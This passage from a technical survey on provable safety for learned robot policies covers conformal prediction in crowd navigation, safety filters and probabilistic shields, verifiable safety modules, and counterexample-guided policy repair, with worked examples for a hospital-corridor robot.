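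Recording new paths under the new policy leaves the same problem, because the new paths give a new radius, the planner drives differently with that radius, and people respond to the different driving.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, measured how much a learned policy can come to rely on people's reactions. They trained one version among simulated people who avoid the robot and another among people who ignore it, then tested both in both crowds:

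| Trained among people who | Collisions when people avoid the robot | Collisions when people ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the robot | 0.93% | 49.52% |
| Ignore the robot | 0.08% | 2.93% |

The version trained among people who made way for the robot collided in half of its runs once people stopped doing so. Real crowds include both people who make way and people who don't, since some walk while looking at their phones.

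A general remedy is *robust* conformal prediction, which enlarges the radius until it is valid for every distribution of paths within a stated distance of the recorded one. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses it for planning when traffic density, visibility or social norms differ from those in the data. When the robot's own policy causes the shift, the developer has to know before deploying it how large the shift could be.

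### Enlarging the radius before each update

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, derive the size of the shift from limits on how strongly people react. Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. Run the present policy many times and record how people walk.
2. Calculate from these paths the radius q that the present policy needs.
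3. Add the furthest that switching to the next policy could move anyone's path. The sum is the next radius.
4. Plan the next policy with this radius, deploy it and start again.

The distance in step 3 is at most β times the largest change in the robot's commands, where β comes from Lipschitz constants for the robot and for people. If the commands in the corridor are velocities, a change of 0.1 metres per second can displace the robot by up to 1 metre after 20 half-second steps. If displacing the robot by 1 metre changes a person's next position by at most 2 centimetres, the person's path can move by at most 0.4 metres over the 20 steps, so β is 4. Doubling the horizon would quadruple β. If a person's own displacement could also grow by 10% per step, β would be about 11.5 over the original 20 steps.

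The next radius depends on the next policy, which in turn depends on the radius. A program can search for a radius that fits by planning with many candidates. The faster alternative assumes one more Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the planned commands change for each metre of radius. Multiplying it by β gives κ, the furthest that people's paths can move for each metre by which the radius changes. If the present radius is r, the next one, r′, must satisfy

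r′ ≥ q + κ |r′ − r|

The smallest solution, valid for κ < 1, is

r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ) if q ≤ r

r′ = (q − κr) / (1 − κ) if q > r

Suppose the robot starts with a radius of 2 metres, the recorded paths require only 0.8 metres, and κ is 0.2. The next radius is (0.8 + 0.4) / 1.2 = 1.0 metre. The extra 0.2 metres allow for people's response to a robot that passes a metre closer. If the next recordings require 1.2 metres, the radius grows to (1.2 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 1.25 metres.

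Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues proved that each new policy breaks the safety limit in a run with probability at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ over the paths recorded just before the update. The guarantee applies to each policy, including those produced before the radius settles.

The proof needs an initial radius that is already safe. The paper suggests choosing one large enough for any policy the robot might use, but a radius that large may leave the robot no route through a narrow corridor. The planner must also find a route after every update. It fixes all the robot's commands before the run, so the robot can't respond to what people actually do. Cherenson and Panagou cite a 2026 sequel on controllers that do respond.

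The Lipschitz constants for people are again the weakest part. If the robot starts a few centimetres further left, someone who meets it head-on may pass on the other side and end up more than a metre from where they would have been. Developers can estimate β from data, but the proof requires a true upper limit.

The radius settles if κ is below 1/3 and some radius r* is exactly as large as people's behaviour requires when the robot uses it. Apart from sampling error, each update then multiplies the gap between the radius and r* by at most 2κ / (1 − κ). For κ = 0.2 this factor is 0.5, so the gap at least halves. For κ = 0.4 it is 1.33, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the radius settles, although the safety guarantee for each update still holds.

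The procedure can also require many runs. To reach confidence 1 − δ, it calculates q with a stricter failure bound, ε − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of runs. For ε = 1% and 95% confidence, this bound is positive only if n is at least 14,979, so every update must be preceded by about 42 hours of ten-second windows. Choosing the rank as Cherenson and Panagou do would reduce the minimum to 299 windows, or about 50 minutes.

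### Results with a simulated pedestrian and drones

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the procedure only in simulation, with a failure bound of 10%. In the first study, a car drives past a pedestrian who moves away when the car comes close. The predictor deliberately ignores this reaction. Each update used 1,000 runs. The radius shrank from its large starting value to about 0.78, and the pedestrian stayed inside the tube at the required rate throughout.

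They also tried recalculating the radius after each update without the extra allowance. The pedestrian almost never stayed inside the tube in the early rounds, and did so more often only once the radius had stopped changing. A radius calculated once, from paths the pedestrian walked without the car, was even smaller, about 0.54. With that radius, the car took a route that scored better on its planning objective, but the pedestrian was almost always outside the tube. Leaving the tube does not necessarily lead to a collision, because this simulated pedestrian always moves away from the car.

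In the second study, a drone flew among five others with learned policies, starting with a radius of 8 metres. The first 200 runs showed that about 1.31 metres was enough, so with κ = 0.6 the formula gave an updated radius of (1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 ≈ 3.82 metres. By the fifth update the radius was about 1 metre. The radius settled even though κ was well above 1/3, where the convergence theorem does not apply.

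No drone collided under any of the methods compared, including those without the allowance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones, which had learned to avoid collisions and hardly changed their behaviour when the policy changed. The study shows that the radius can shrink, but gives no evidence that the allowance prevents collisions. The radius was the largest of five, each calculated for one drone. This guarantees that each drone stays in its tube with at least 90% probability, but the probability that all five do so at once could be lower.

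Cherenson and Panagou provide some of the missing evidence, but they studied teams of cooperating robots instead of people. Ground and aerial robots moved in formation past obstacles, and each update used 300 simulated missions. When the calculation didn't allow for the shift, the robots' errors stayed within the calculated margins less often than the required 90%, and more robots collided after the first update. When each robot calculated its margin alone, ignoring changes in the others' margins, the rate for the aerial robots also fell below 90% after the fifth update.

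### Methods that control an average over time

Adaptive conformal methods correct the radius while the robot is driving, and they need neither exchangeability nor Lipschitz constants. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (2022) is an early example.

Suppose the target miss rate is 10%, where a miss means that a person is further from their predicted position than the radius. The program increases the radius by 9 centimetres after each miss and reduces it by 1 centimetre after each step without one. The radius stays level only if one step in ten is a miss. After T steps, the observed miss rate differs from 10% by the total change in the radius, in metres, divided by 0.1 × T. If the radius has changed by no more than 2 metres after 10,000 steps, the miss rate is between 9.8% and 10.2%, whatever people did.

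This guarantee applies to the whole period, not to any one run. In the corridor, someone is near the robot in only about one step in twenty, so an average miss rate of 10% could include a miss on every one of those steps.

Guo, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *CoCoNav*, extend the idea from prediction errors to the robot's actual distance from people. An ordinary planner proposes a route, and a separate check accepts it only if it stays clear of every predicted position by the current radius plus a margin. If the route fails, the program checks some slower or turning manoeuvres, and brakes if none of them passes. The theorem limits the share of steps on which the robot is too close to somebody. This share is at most the sum of four terms:

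- the target miss rate
- a term r_T that shrinks as the number of steps grows
- the share of steps on which the robot failed to track a relevant pedestrian
- the share of steps on which no manoeuvre passed the check, braking included

The theorem does not bound the last two terms, which could be large in a dense crowd. The second term, r_T, shrinks very slowly. If a tuning constant in its formula is 1, r_T is still about 17% after 10,000 steps and 11% after a million.

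The measured results are better than this bound suggests, but they come from small samples. Guo and colleagues ran ten simulated trials in each of nine settings, with 4 to 12 pedestrians. In every setting, the robot reached its goal in at least 80% of trials and collided in at most 10%. Even ten trials without a collision only support an upper bound of 26% on the collision rate at 95% confidence. In a separate comparison with eight pedestrians walking in all directions, the same planner collided in 20% of runs, compared with 10% in the main test of that setting.

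An older adaptive planner had the opposite weakness. When eight pedestrians came towards the robot, the planner's radius grew so large that the robot never reached the goal in time.

### Learned crowd policies

The policy of Yao and colleagues, called GenSafeNav in later work, receives the predicted positions of nearby people and an adaptive radius for each prediction. Reinforcement learning rewards the policy for reaching the goal and keeps its average intrusion into the circles around people at roughly a set limit. This training does not prove a bound on the probability of a collision.

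The evidence for its safety is therefore experimental. In simulations with 20 people in a 12-by-12-metre square, the policy reached its goal in 96.93% of runs and collided in 2.93%. The two earlier learned policies in the comparison collided in 10.91% and 13.81% of runs. The policy's collision rate rose to 12.75% when a fifth of the people could walk at up to 2 metres per second, twice the robot's top speed, and to 5.71% when people walked in tight groups. It fell to 1.04% when people were simulated with a different walking model.

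*Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026) replaces the circles with ellipses. Predictions are often wrong mainly in one direction, such as how far someone will have walked. If the errors reach 1 metre along the path but only 0.3 metres across it, a circle has to cover 3.1 square metres and an ellipse 0.9. The method learns the ellipse's shape from past errors and adapts its size. In training, the penalty for unsafe behaviour also depends on the worst 5% of recent runs instead of the average.

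They compared three policies in 1,250 runs per condition. These are the collision rates:

| Crowd | GenSafeNav | New training, circles | New training, ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 2.72% | Not reported | 2.24% |
| Fast stream crossing the robot's route | 26.80% | 25.52% | 21.36% |
| Two streams merging on the route | 19.92% | 15.20% | 13.28% |
| Most people speed up during the run | 30.08% | 25.12% | 24.32% |

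The ellipses account for most of the improvement in the crossing stream but little of it when people speed up. Even the best policy collides roughly six to eleven times as often in the unfamiliar crowds as in the familiar one.

Li and colleagues do not prove a safety theorem, and their method also loses the long-run guarantee on the miss rate because it caps the regions at the equivalent of a 1-metre radius. In the crossing and merging streams, the ellipses contained people's actual positions 79% to 88% of the time on average, below the 90% target. The ellipses still came closer to the target than the circles, which contained the positions 73% to 85% of the time, and the ellipses were 60% smaller.

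Coverage also fell when the robot most needed it. In the crossing stream, the circles for the next quarter of a second contained 88% of people's positions after 2.5 seconds, 52% after 10 seconds, and 91% after 20 seconds. The ellipses contained 74% after 10 seconds.

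## Guaranteeing the policy together with a safety filter

When a policy is too large to verify, a developer can put a *safety filter* between it and the motors. The filter checks each proposed action and replaces it if it looks unsafe. If the filter works whatever the policy proposes, the developer only has to verify the filter. Researchers who work with MDPs usually call such a filter a *shield*.

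### One control step

Thumm and Althoff (2022), in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, designed a filter for a robot arm that shares a workbench with a person. The learned policy chooses a new target position about every 0.2 seconds. The filter runs every 4 milliseconds:

1. It plans the next short movement towards the target, followed by braking to a full stop.
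2. It calculates all the space the arm will sweep through before it stops, and all the space the person could reach in that time if no part of the body moves faster than 2 metres per second.
3. If the two spaces don't overlap, the arm makes the short movement.
4. If they overlap, the arm carries out the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check.

The proof is by induction. The arm starts at rest, which counts as safe, and moves only when it has a verified way to stop afterwards. It will therefore always be at rest before a person can touch it, as long as the assumptions about people, sensors and brakes hold.

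Suppose the corridor robot brakes at 1 metre per second squared. From a speed of 1 metre per second, it takes one second and half a metre to stop, and in that second a person can come 2 metres closer. The filter must therefore brake when anyone is within 2.5 metres, plus an allowance for body size and sensor error. At half the speed, the 2.5 metres falls to about 1.1, so the robot can still move slowly near people.

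Thumm and Althoff tested the filter in simulation with recorded human movements. Without it, the arm collided with the person in about 20% of episodes. With it, the arm was never moving at the moment of contact, and it reached its goal about as often as without the filter (65% of episodes). About 10% of episodes still ended with the person walking into the stationary arm, which Thumm and Althoff count as a "safe collision".

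### Slowing down instead of stopping

A robot that must stop before every contact can't hand anyone a tool, as *Human-Robot Gym* (2023) points out. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) therefore allows contact if the arm has too little kinetic energy to cause injury. The limit depends on whether the body part can move away or might be clamped, for example between the arm and the table. In one later experiment, the limit for a hand was 0.265 joules in free contact and 0.014 joules when clamped. The filter determines which kind of contact is possible and applies the stricter limit only where clamping could occur.

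A limit on total energy also slows the arm when it is moving away from the person. In *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation*, Zanella, Roozing and Califano (2026) limit only the energy of motion towards the expected contact. In their experiments, this allowed about four times the peak speed for the same energy limit.

Filters can also make the policy they protect perform worse. Most policies that learn from demonstrations are trained without a filter, so if a filter pushes the arm off its path, the policy faces situations that were missing from its training. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, avoid this with a filter that only brakes the arm along the policy's planned path. When a real arm sorted blocks beside a person, it succeeded in 80% of runs with this filter and 43% with one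 that steered it off that path.

Across all tasks, including taking blocks from a person's hand, the average success rate was 80% with the braking filter and 79% without any filter. The unfiltered arm broke the safety limits in 56% of time steps, and the filtered arm never did. These limits are strict, since an arm can break them without touching anyone if it moves too fast where a hand could reach.

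### Filters that bound a probability

The filters described so far rule out harmful contact under worst-case human motion. In a corridor, this could force the robot to crawl past every closed door in case somebody runs out. A probabilistic shield instead uses a model of how likely that is and permits actions that carry a small risk.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) describes a shield that restricts a robot's actions according to their risk over the next ten steps, assuming the robot makes the safest possible choices after the action. A parameter δ sets how far an action's risk may exceed the smallest available. With δ = 0.5, the shield permits up to twice the smallest risk. If the risk beside a person is 0.4% for braking, 0.6% for slowing down and 1% for continuing, the robot may brake or slow down but not continue.

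In a simulated warehouse, shielding a forklift at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate during training from 16% to 71%. But Jansen and colleagues warn that a sequence of bad choices can still make a violation likely, because the calculation assumes the robot will behave as safely as possible later.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield of this general kind can both enforce a probability limit and leave alone every policy that already meets it. Suppose a lift takes the robot to the first or second floor with equal probability. On either floor it can drive slowly without risk, or fast with a 2% risk of collision, and the overall limit is 1%. A policy that drives fast on only one of the floors has a 1% risk, so it meets the limit. To leave every such policy alone, a shield must allow fast driving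 on each floor, but then it also allows a policy that drives fast on both, which has a 2% risk.

When the robot arrives on the first floor and the policy proposes to drive fast, the shield cannot determine what the policy would have done on the second floor. It must either permit fast driving on both floors, which allows an unsafe policy, or forbid it on at least one, which interferes with an acceptable policy.

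One way to keep the total risk within a limit is to decide in advance where the robot may take risks. The safety filter, or shield, starts by permitting only the safest actions. A program then permits more actions from recorded runs, one at a time, and recalculates the worst-case probability of failure after each addition. A simulated delivery drone had a 24% probability of crashing without a shield. With a limit of 5%, the shield reduced this to 5.0% and accepted 25.9% of the policy's choices, compared with 20.7% for a shield that tolerated no risk. In a power-management problem, a variant of the older δ-shield left the failure probability at 47.9%, whatever the limit.

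The program may add permissions only between runs. Heck and colleagues proved that adding them during a run can make the result unsafe, even if every version of the shield is safe by itself.

These shields need the true transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) estimates them from samples, so its guarantee holds with a stated confidence. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned risk estimate.

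*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) presents a probabilistic filter for robot arms among objects that hardly move. The filter samples possible arm positions near the current one and shrinks the permitted region until it passes a statistical test. The test is meant to show, with 99.5% confidence, that at most 2% of the region's volume leads to a collision. Over ten consecutive actions, the confidence that all ten regions meet this standard falls to 95%. As in *From Global to Local*, the 2% is a share of volume, not a probability of collision. The experiments used 1,024 samples per test, but the theorem's formula requires about 2,100 at these settings.

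### A small verifiable module inside a large policy

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* splits the policy into two parts. A large *controller* condenses the camera image and the instruction into between 12 and 128 numbers, each from −1 to 1. A small *safety module*, with two layers of 32 neurons, combines these numbers with readings from a simple sensor, such as a laser scanner, and chooses the action. The verification program examines only the safety module and checks its rules for every set of numbers the controller could output, so a proved rule holds even if the controller mistakes a person for a piece of furniture.

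The rules are simple. For example, the indoor robot must not drive forward when its forward laser rays measure less than 20 centimetres. Collisions with moving people are still possible because the robot chooses an action every quarter of a second, and in that time someone walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 37 centimetres.

The verification program divides the module's possible inputs into a certified region and the rest. In the simulations, the target was 99.99% confidence that the module breaks a rule on at most 0.5% of the certified region. While the robot drives, the module's action goes straight to the motors if the input is in the certified region. Otherwise, a shield checks the action and replaces it if it breaks a rule.

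Three bounds follow. Let v be the certified share of all inputs, and ρ the permitted error rate within that share. Let d be how many times more often the robot meets its most frequent inputs than it would if all inputs were equally frequent.

- The share of steps that break a rule is at most ρ · d · v, with the stated confidence.
- The share of steps in which the shield might intervene is at most d · (1 − v).
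- The reward lost through interventions is at most T · d · (1 − v) · R, where T is the number of steps in a run and R is the highest possible reward for a run.

For the indoor robot, v is 0.789. If d were 1, at most 0.4% of steps would break a rule and the shield could intervene in at most 21%. But real rooms produce only a small fraction of all conceivable laser readings, so d is probably much larger. With d = 50, the bound on rule-breaking steps is 20% and the bound on interventions exceeds 100%. The bound on lost reward is too loose to be useful even with d = 1, because over 500 steps it allows a loss of 105 times the highest possible reward.

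The measured results are much better than the bounds:

| Simulated robot | Certified share | Success without shield | Success with shield | Rule violations without shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc in a 2D arena | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Stretch 2, indoors | 78.9% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% | 0.12% |
| Stretch 2, with a vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% | 1.13% |
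| GO2 (four-legged), outdoors | 82.7% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% | 0.74% |

There were no violations with the shield. Replacing about one in ninety of the vision-language-action model's actions lowered its success rate by 12 percentage points, so a low intervention rate doesn't guarantee a small drop in task success.

### Abstaining when every option looks bad

Some systems built on vision-language-action models generate several candidate actions and carry out the one that a scoring program ranks highest. This helps only if at least one candidate is safe. *BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) adds the option of carrying out none of them. A small network predicts from the camera images and the proposed action whether the robot will use too much force. The robot abstains if the predicted risk of the best candidate is above a threshold set by a form of conformal prediction.

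In simulated pick-and-place tasks with eight candidates, 8.6% of the chosen actions were unsafe when the robot could not abstain. With abstention allowed and a target of 5%, the robot acted in 78% of cases, and typically 2.7% of its actions were unsafe. Singh and colleagues repeatedly divided the data into new training, calibration and test sets, and the rate of unsafe actions stayed within 5% in 86% of the divisions.

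The theorem states that at most 5% of the actions *carried out* are unsafe, but the threshold formula limits unsafe actions to 5% of *all* decisions, including abstentions. If the robot acts in 78% of cases, that limit allows up to 6.4% of the actions carried out to be unsafe.

Singh and colleagues also tried two scores that need no extra network: the policy's confidence in its chosen action and the disagreement among the candidate actions. Both had a correlation of 0.98 with the amount of random noise used to create the candidates. The system made the candidates by adding noise to a single action, so their spread reflected the noise setting rather than the policy's uncertainty. The scores' correlations with safety violations were only 0.05 and 0.01 in absolute value, against 0.38 for the trained network. When the candidates were sampled from the policy instead, these correlations rose to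 0.25 and 0.20, still well below the trained network's 0.40.

When the noise exceeded the calibrated range, the guarantee failed and 8.7% of executed actions were unsafe. All the experiments were simulated. *BOKBO* does not specify what the robot should do after it abstains, and doing nothing near a person also needs a safety check.

### Sensors, fallbacks and hidden decline

A worst-case filter allows no harmful contact while its assumptions hold, so the probability of such contact is at most the probability that an assumption fails. The developer of the corridor robot can test for failed assumptions without waiting for collisions. If a more accurate tracking system finds no missed person, no one faster than 2 metres per second and no braking fault in 299 independent windows, the probability of harmful contact per window is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. As with collision-free trials,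 bounding the risk over a whole shift requires far more windows.

People whom the sensors miss are a particular concern. Thumm and colleagues assume that the sensors locate the person within a known error and delay, which they achieved with a motion-tracking system that a hospital corridor does not have. On the physical robot in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, the software replaced missing laser readings with the maximum range of 3 metres, so a glass door that returns no signal would look like open space. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) proposes shields that account for sensor noise, but they still need correct probabilities for the sensor's errors.

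The fallback must also be safe. In the *TASC* simulations, halting the robot led to more collisions. If the safety property includes collisions in which a person walks into a stationary robot, a proof that the robot stops in time doesn't bound them. Stopping can also leave an arm pressing on a trapped hand. The filter of Thumm and colleagues limits the energy of the first impact but leaves sustained clamping to a separate reaction. Other filters move the robot away instead. The one in *CarryOn* (2026) carries out the safe first part of a planned sequence, or makes a short retreat if the first action is already blocked. A retreat is safe only if nobody is standing behind the robot.

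A good filter can also hide a bad policy, because results with the filter don't show how much the robot depends on it. In 18 runs with the physical Stretch 2, the robot reached its goal 61.1% of the time with or without the shield. It collided in 27.8% of runs without the shield and in none with it, which supports a 95% upper bound of 15% on the collision probability with the shield.

Suppose the corridor robot's filter misses one dangerous proposal in a hundred. The old policy makes such a proposal in 0.5% of windows, and the updated policy does so in 20%. If every missed proposal leads to a collision, the collision probabilities are 0.005% and 0.2%, so both policies meet the 1% requirement. If a dirty sensor then makes the filter miss one proposal in ten, the old policy's risk rises to 0.05% and the updated policy's to 2%, which is above the limit. Developers therefore need to record how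 often the filter intervenes as well as how often the robot collides. The recorded interventions also show where the policy fails and can be used as training data to correct it.

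## From a verified unsafe manoeuvre to a revised policy

A robot that meets the requirement "at most a 1% chance of collision in ten seconds" can still collide occasionally, so a single collision doesn't show that its policy violates the requirement. A developer has to show that the probability of collision exceeds 1%, and trials can provide statistical evidence of this. If the true probability were 1%, seven or more of 299 independent ten-second windows would contain a collision only about 3% of the time, so seven collisions would be good evidence that the policy fails. A developer with a model of the system can also work out which sequences of events push the collision probability above the limit, and use them to correct the policy.

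### Counterexamples to a probability bound

*Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2017) defines a counterexample to a probability limit as a set of runs that all reach the unsafe state and whose probabilities add up to more than the limit. Each run ends when it reaches that state, so no probability is counted twice. A minimal counterexample contains as few runs as possible. A program can find one by listing the failing runs from most to least probable until their total probability exceeds the limit.

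The corridor policy breaks the 1% limit when it starts near a person, and two runs are enough to prove it:

- near, collision: 0.01
- near, near, collision: 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

Together they have a probability of 0.011. All the other failing runs raise the total to 0.0204, but the proof doesn't need them.

From "clear", the policy first breaks the limit at 21 steps. A minimal counterexample for 21 steps contains more than 1,000 runs, because even the most likely run (clear, near, collision) has a probability of 0.0005. All of these runs pass through "near", since the table has no direct transition from "clear" to "collision".

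Ji and Filieri (2023), in *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)*, use the smallest part of the model that breaks the limit by itself, which is more help to someone correcting the policy than a list of a thousand runs. For the corridor robot that starts near a person, this part is the transitions from "near" to "near" and from "near" to "collision". These transitions alone give a collision probability of 0.01 / (1 − 0.10), or about 0.0111. The developer can conclude that the robot's behaviour beside a person is enough to break the limit, however rarely it meets anyone else.

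If nothing in the model is random, a counterexample is a starting state from which the policy reaches the unsafe set. Several of the repair methods below use such counterexamples and try to rule out failure completely, which is a stricter aim than keeping its probability below 1%.

### Searching for failures

*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) distinguishes falsifiers from verifiers. A falsifier reports only genuine counterexamples but may miss some. A verifier also finds a counterexample whenever one exists, so the policy is safe if it finds none.

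Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, measured how much a falsifier can miss. They looked for sensor readings that would make a small wheeled robot drive into an obstacle when it could have turned away. They checked 780 policies for three types of collision, and a verifier found such readings in 2,126 of the 2,340 checks. A falsifier that searched using the network's gradients found them in only 1,421.

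Ordinary performance figures can also miss risks. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, trained policies to steer a simulated TurtleBot3 robot past eight pillars. They first judged each policy by the average number of time steps per run that the robot spent within half a metre of an obstacle.

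Every state in the recorded runs then went through a reachability check. A program calculated ranges guaranteed to contain any speed and turning rate the network could choose if each input were wrong by up to 0.01. A simulation moved the robot for one control step with each of nine combinations of speed and turning rate from these ranges. The state counted as safe if the robot always stayed more than 0.4 metres from the obstacles.

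| Policy | Average cost | Runs with a collision | States judged safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCPO (limits the average cost) | 1.17 | 4.0% | 97.4% |
| VIA (limits the cost of the worst tenth of runs) | 1.52 | 1.7% | 99.1% |
| TD3 (no safety limit in training) | Not reported | 15.0% | 98.4% |

RCPO had the lowest average cost of all the policies with a safety limit, but more of its states failed the check than did VIA's. Even in runs that reached the goal, 1.5% of RCPO's states failed, compared with 0.4% of VIA's. In a state that fails the check, a small sensor error could take the robot too close to an obstacle.

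The evidence against average cost is not strong, because the two policies differed by only 0.35, while the variation between training attempts was about 1.5. The share of safe states doesn't rank policies reliably either. TD3 did better on it than RCPO but collided almost four times as often. On a physical robot, a Clearpath Jackal, VIA's collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8.0%, while its share of safe states stayed at about 99%. He et al. acknowledge that the check does not prove that the closed loop is safe. For repair, the check is mainly useful for locating states where the policy leaves too little margin.

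### The repair loop in the corridor

Most repair methods follow the same loop, which Boetius and Leue set out in general form:

1. Search for counterexamples.
2. Change the policy until it no longer fails on any counterexample found so far.
3. Search again and add any new counterexamples to the collection.
4. Stop when the policy no longer fails on any of them.

The collection keeps old counterexamples because a change that removes one failure can bring back another.

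Suppose the developer of the corridor robot wants the 1% limit to hold from "near" as well as from "clear", and retrains the policy to brake harder beside people. This halves the per-step collision probability in "near" to 0.005 and raises the probability of returning to "clear" to 0.895. The recursion now gives a 20-step collision probability of about 0.0050 from "clear" and 0.0102 from "near". The probability from "near" is still above 1%, so the developer has to revise the policy and verify it again.

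In the new counterexample, the transitions from "near" to itself and to "collision" contribute only about 0.56%. To exceed 1%, the counterexample must also include runs in which the robot gets clear of one person and then meets another. The developer can therefore try a different remedy, making encounters less frequent. If the robot keeps to the emptier side of the corridor and meets people in 4% of steps instead of 5%, the collision probability from "near" falls to 0.93%, and both requirements hold.

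A repair can also have side effects that cancel its benefit. A robot that brakes harder may take longer to get past people. Suppose the probability that someone is still close by at the next step rises from 0.10 to 0.60. Each step beside a person is still only half as dangerous as before, but there are many more such steps:

| Policy | From clear | From near |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0099 | 0.0204 |
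| Halved collision probability in "near" | 0.0050 | 0.0102 |
| The same, with fewer encounters | 0.0040 | 0.0093 |
| Halved collision probability, but longer encounters | 0.0098 | 0.0209 |

With longer encounters, the risk from "near" is slightly higher than before the repair. The developer would miss this if they checked only the collision probability per step, so each new version needs a full check with a newly measured table.

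### Training on counterexamples

The corridor developer has to decide how to retrain the policy, but some methods feed counterexamples directly into training. Zhou and Li did this for policies learned from an expert's demonstrations. Demonstrations seldom include failures because a failure could wreck the machine. As a result, the learner may never find out what to avoid.

In one example, an agent crosses an eight-by-eight grid, moving at random 20% of the time. The expert's policy has a 24.6% probability of entering a forbidden area within 64 steps. Zhou and Li trained a policy on 10,000 demonstrations that all avoided this area. The resulting policy had an 82.6% probability of entering it.

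The learner assumes that the expert is maximising a reward, which is a weighted sum of features such as closeness to certain squares. It looks for weights under which the expert earns more than the learner's earlier policies, then computes the best policy for those weights. Zhou and Li added the aim that safe policies should earn more than the counterexamples. A number k between 0 and 1 balances the two aims, and at k = 1 only imitation counts. The procedure is:

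1. Start with any policy that meets the safety limit, even a useless one, and set k to 1.
2. Learn a new policy and check it with a model checker.
3. If it fails, add a counterexample to the collection and move k halfway towards its lower limit, which is initially 0.
4. If it passes, store it, raise the lower limit to the present k, and reset k to 1.
5. Stop when a safe policy is close enough to the expert's, or when k has almost reached its lower limit. In the second case, return the stored policy that is closest to the expert's.

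Zhou and Li proved that this procedure always ends and returns a policy that meets the limit, although in the worst case it returns the policy it started with. In the grid, with a limit of 5%, the procedure returned a policy with a 4.2% probability of entering the forbidden area.

They also tested the method on a cart that balances a pole. A violation meant that the pole leaned too far while the cart was too far from the centre:

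| Limit on violations | Probability of a violation | Average steps balanced |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 49.1% | 165 |
| 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest policy | 0.0% | 8 |

The safest policy lets the pole fall before the cart has moved far. A limit of 10% reduced performance only slightly, but at 5% the policy balanced the pole for only half as long as the imitation policy. The policy trained with the 30% limit was less safe and less capable than the one trained with 10%, so the procedure doesn't reliably find the best policy for a given limit. Zhou and Li built the cart's model from sampled data, so these probabilities are estimates without a confidence level.

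Ji and Filieri turn each counterexample into a small training simulation. Their agent starts with no knowledge of its surroundings and learns by trial and error. A statistical test monitors how often it fails. When failures become too frequent, the program interrupts the exploration and takes these steps:

1. It groups the states visited so far into boxes, so that every unsafe state lies in a box marked unsafe, and estimates the transition probabilities between boxes from the recorded runs.
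2. It finds a smallest set of transitions that breaks the safety limit. To find different counterexamples, it repeats the search while excluding some of the transitions already used.
3. It replays recorded transitions inside each counterexample and penalises the agent whenever it reaches an unsafe state.
4. It lets the agent return to the real environment.

For the corridor robot, step 3 would mean practising encounters with people, without spending time on the empty corridor.

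Ji and Filieri tested the method on four simulated navigation problems. The share of safe runs during exploration rose in all four, for example from 0.299 to 0.572 in one grid world and from 0.681 to 0.775 for a simulated Mars rover. The average relative increase over standard training was 40.3%. On the two problems where they could also test an earlier safety method, the average increase over that method was 29.1%. The rover's average reward fell from 0.947 to 0.86.

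These figures describe how often the agent stayed safe while it was learning, but don't bound the failure probability of the finished policy. Ji and Filieri also state that training eventually converges to a policy that earns the highest possible reward and meets the safety limit, if such a policy exists. This claim doesn't cover problems where meeting the limit reduces the reward, as it would for a delivery robot that has to slow down near people.

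Repair takes a lot of computation when every change to the weights requires new simulations. It is also hard to calculate how a small change to the weights affects safety many steps later, because the effect can grow enormously as it passes repeatedly through the network. To address this, Boetius and Leue propose a *safety critic*, a second network that predicts the smallest safety margin during a run from its starting state. A negative margin means failure.

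Repair with a critic alternates between adjusting the critic and adjusting the policy. A training program adjusts the critic until it gives a negative prediction for every known counterexample. The program then adjusts the policy until the critic's predictions are no longer negative, while keeping the reward as high as possible. A simulation tests whether the failures are gone, and if any remain, the program repeats both adjustments.

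This can go on forever. After the policy changes, the critic's new training data may no longer include the original policy's failures, so the critic may rate that policy as safe. The policy can then return to its original weights, and the cycle repeats. Boetius and Leue suggest keeping the old unsafe runs in the critic's training data to prevent this. Even then, the outer loop may never stop finding new counterexamples. Their paper covers only systems without randomness and reports no experiments.

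### Keeping the repair small

In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained policies on a safety filter's interventions to make those interventions rare, partly because the filter was slow. In their driving simulation, the car needed a new command every 0.03 seconds. The network chose an action in 0.0003 seconds, but the filter took 0.39 seconds on average.

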